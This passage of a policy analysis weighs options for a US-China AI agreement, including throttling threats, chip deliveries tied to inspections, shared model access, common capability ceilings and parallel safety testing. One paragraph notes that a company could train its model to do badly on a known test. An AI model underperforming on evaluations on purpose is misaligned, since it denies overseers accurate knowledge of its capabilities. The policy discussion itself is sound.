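In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. In the calculation above, a credible threat would lower the share of control that China could expect from a race, and so the share it would demand in a deal. If throttling cut the expected share from 50% to 30%, and China put the risk of a race at 20%, it would accept a 7% share instead of 25%.

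The threat will work only if Beijing believes that the pressure will come if it refuses a slowdown and stop if it agrees. Washington has weakened the threat by restricting chips and rented compute without asking for a slowdown in return. It has already used much of the pressure it could have threatened, and has given Beijing little reason to think a concession would bring relief.

Washington could threaten to restrict other trade instead, but modest threats would be too small to sway Beijing. The two governments have discussed lowering tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Even a 20% tariff on all $30 billion of the Chinese goods would come to $6 billion a year, equal to 3% to 6% of China's estimated AI spending in 2026. Wider restrictions would hurt more, but Beijing could respond with its own. The two countries still disagree over China's supplies of rare earths, metals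 that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and their trade truce expires in January.

China's investment makes some of its companies more vulnerable to throttling. Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance rely on computing power abroad, so they would have a reason to press for a deal. Huawei and other domestic chipmakers would gain customers from the same restrictions, and Beijing already wants to build up that industry. The threat will weaken as the industry grows, so throttling would probably have more effect in 2027 than in 2030.

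Thorbecke opposes bargaining of this kind. She argues that the safety talks must stay separate from the economic contest because existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has similarly warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. But the two subjects would be hard to separate, because Bessent handles both and the leaders discuss AI and tariffs at the same meetings. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle the tariff cuts and the trade truce.

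### Chips in return for verified limits

Washington could also relax its chip controls if China accepted limits that inspectors could check. This would answer the charge that Washington is trying to contain China. It might also help verification, because licensed chips come with sales records. Chinese companies would have less need for smuggled chips, so inspectors would have fewer unknown chips to find.

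The main danger is that China could keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. If Washington delivered all 3.4 million chips that companies have asked to sell there, the American cloud companies' advantage in compute would fall from about 6:1 to less than 3:1. Washington could reduce the risk by sending the chips in instalments and stopping if China failed an inspection. With equal deliveries over three years, a breach after the first year would leave China with about 1.1 million extra chips, a 42% increase on what its companies use now.

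The H200 may also be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them while China builds its own chip industry, though Beijing's import restrictions are at least part of the reason. China would more likely ask for newer chips or chipmaking machines. Newer chips would add more compute immediately, but machines would be the riskiest concession because a factory can keep using them long after a deal ends.

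ByteDance and Tencent would benefit most from an offer of chips, since both have large budgets but too few chips to buy. Huawei would lose sales, which would also hurt the investors and local governments that have funded domestic factories. Beijing might therefore accept foreign chips only up to a quota, as it has with the H200. As Chinese factories improve, Washington would have to offer more to get the same limits.

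American politics is a further obstacle. Bessent says Trump has taken a "very firm line" on keeping the H200 as the most advanced chip China may buy, and has played down his own differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between striking deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls on chips and compute, and considers a middle path more likely than either. Beijing would want some assurance that the next official, or the next president, would keep delivering what Washington had promised.

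### Shared methods and access to models

The United States could offer China some of the benefits of advanced AI instead of more chips. Being second in AI would matter less to Beijing if China still shared in those benefits. Plan A, for instance, would have frontier companies publish their algorithms. A more modest deal might guarantee Chinese hospitals and businesses access to American models, or give both countries equal rights to medicines and other discoveries made with AI.

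Publishing algorithms would be a real concession by Washington, because Chinese developers could do much more with the same chips and the US could not take the algorithms back. Access to a finished model is easier to withdraw, so offering it is safer for Washington but less attractive to Beijing. Beijing would rather have its companies short of chips than dependent on Nvidia, so it would not want its hospitals to depend on OpenAI.

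The growth of China's AI companies also makes access to American models less valuable to China. Alibaba and Z.AI sell models that are good enough for many customers, and American competitors would take some of their business. American companies would also worry that Chinese customers would distill their models. They could limit access to particular uses, but a developer could disguise distillation requests as ordinary ones.

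Sharing discoveries avoids much of this problem, because a new drug does not help anyone train a frontier model. Beijing could also present joint medical research as the open, inclusive development its foreign ministry asks for. Such research might make a deal more attractive, but it would not settle who has more strategic control, the issue that makes a freeze unacceptable.

### Shared warning signs and a common ceiling

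An agreement could leave current development alone and take effect only when AI became more dangerous. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and brakes that the two sides could enforce without trusting each other. The governments might agree, for example, to apply the brakes when a model can automate AI research unaided.

The effect on China's position depends on who must stop. If every developer had to stop at the first warning sign, American models would probably show it first, and China would stop some months behind. If each developer had to stop only when its own model reached the danger level, American companies would get there first and wait while Chinese companies caught up. Chinese models take about eleven months to match a leading American one, by scaling01's estimate, so the two countries might be level within a year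 or so.

Beijing should find a ceiling much easier to accept than a freeze. Chinese investors would also lose less, because Z.AI and Moonshot could keep building stronger models until they reached the limit. Washington would give up its lead in models, which Bessent says it must keep, but not its lead in compute. It would worry most about the moment when China caught up, because American companies would have stood still for months while Chinese companies would be advancing at full speed and could continue past the ceiling. Washington would need inspectors in place well before then. More Chinese investment would leave less time to prepare, because China would catch up sooner.

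The governments would also need to agree on the tests. Triolo says they have yet to establish a baseline on the role of government, how to test models, or which models to test. A company could train its model to do badly on a known test or withhold its best model from testing. A common ceiling therefore needs more cooperation on testing than a cap on FLOP does, but China is more likely to agree to it.

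### Safety in parallel and narrow technical exchange

The least ambitious proposals require no bargain over which country leads in AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favours "AI safety in parallel", in which each country works on making its own AI safe and the two exchange useful lessons without first negotiating a treaty. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, who write on technology policy, favour a narrow technical exchange. The two ideas are compatible, since officials who compare testing methods can use what they learn to improve their own countries' rules.

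The dialogue Bessent outlined on 10 November is close to this. He expects the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, keep humans in command, and alert each other promptly to serious incidents. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) predicted in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but the leaders might cooperate on the most dangerous risks. Chen expected them to discuss stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI to attack financial systems or critical infrastructure. Amodei's minimum is a promise by both countries not to use AI to develop biological weapons. All of these terms would leave Chinese companies free to invest as they liked, so Beijing would have little reason to ask for chips or tariff cuts in return.

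As Chinese AI businesses grow, they have more reason to want safety standards. A company that sells models to banks and hospitals, especially abroad, could lose customers after a serious failure, and shared tests could help it win new ones. Companies that give their models away have less reason to want standards, because they cannot withdraw a faulty model once people have downloaded it.

Neither proposal makes anyone slow down, since two companies can follow identical testing rules and still race to finish the next model. Exchanges can also reveal sensitive information. For example, a detailed test for biological risk may help someone build a weapon. Talks can also give governments an excuse to do nothing more. Neither government has treated pacing as a priority or even a possibility, and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warns that important groups may not engage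 with it until one does.

Parallel rules could still slow AI development somewhat if both countries chose similar ones. For example, Congress could require companies to wait 60 days before using a much stronger model for AI research, and Beijing could then adopt the same period under its own law. Neither would have to sign a treaty, and either could return to a shorter wait if the other cheated. Beijing could present its rule as a domestic safety measure so it would not appear to accept American limits. Each government would still need to know whether the other enforced its rule, but a mistake about this would do much less harm with a 60-day wait than with a long pause.

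The Cuban Missile Crisis suggests how a modest exchange might lead to a larger agreement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, nuclear negotiations had produced nothing substantial before the crisis, but Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a limited test ban within nine months of it. Chinese leaders have no comparable experience, but a serious AI incident might give them one. Officials who had already agreed on how to test a model would then have a better chance of reaching a deal before the next model was finished.
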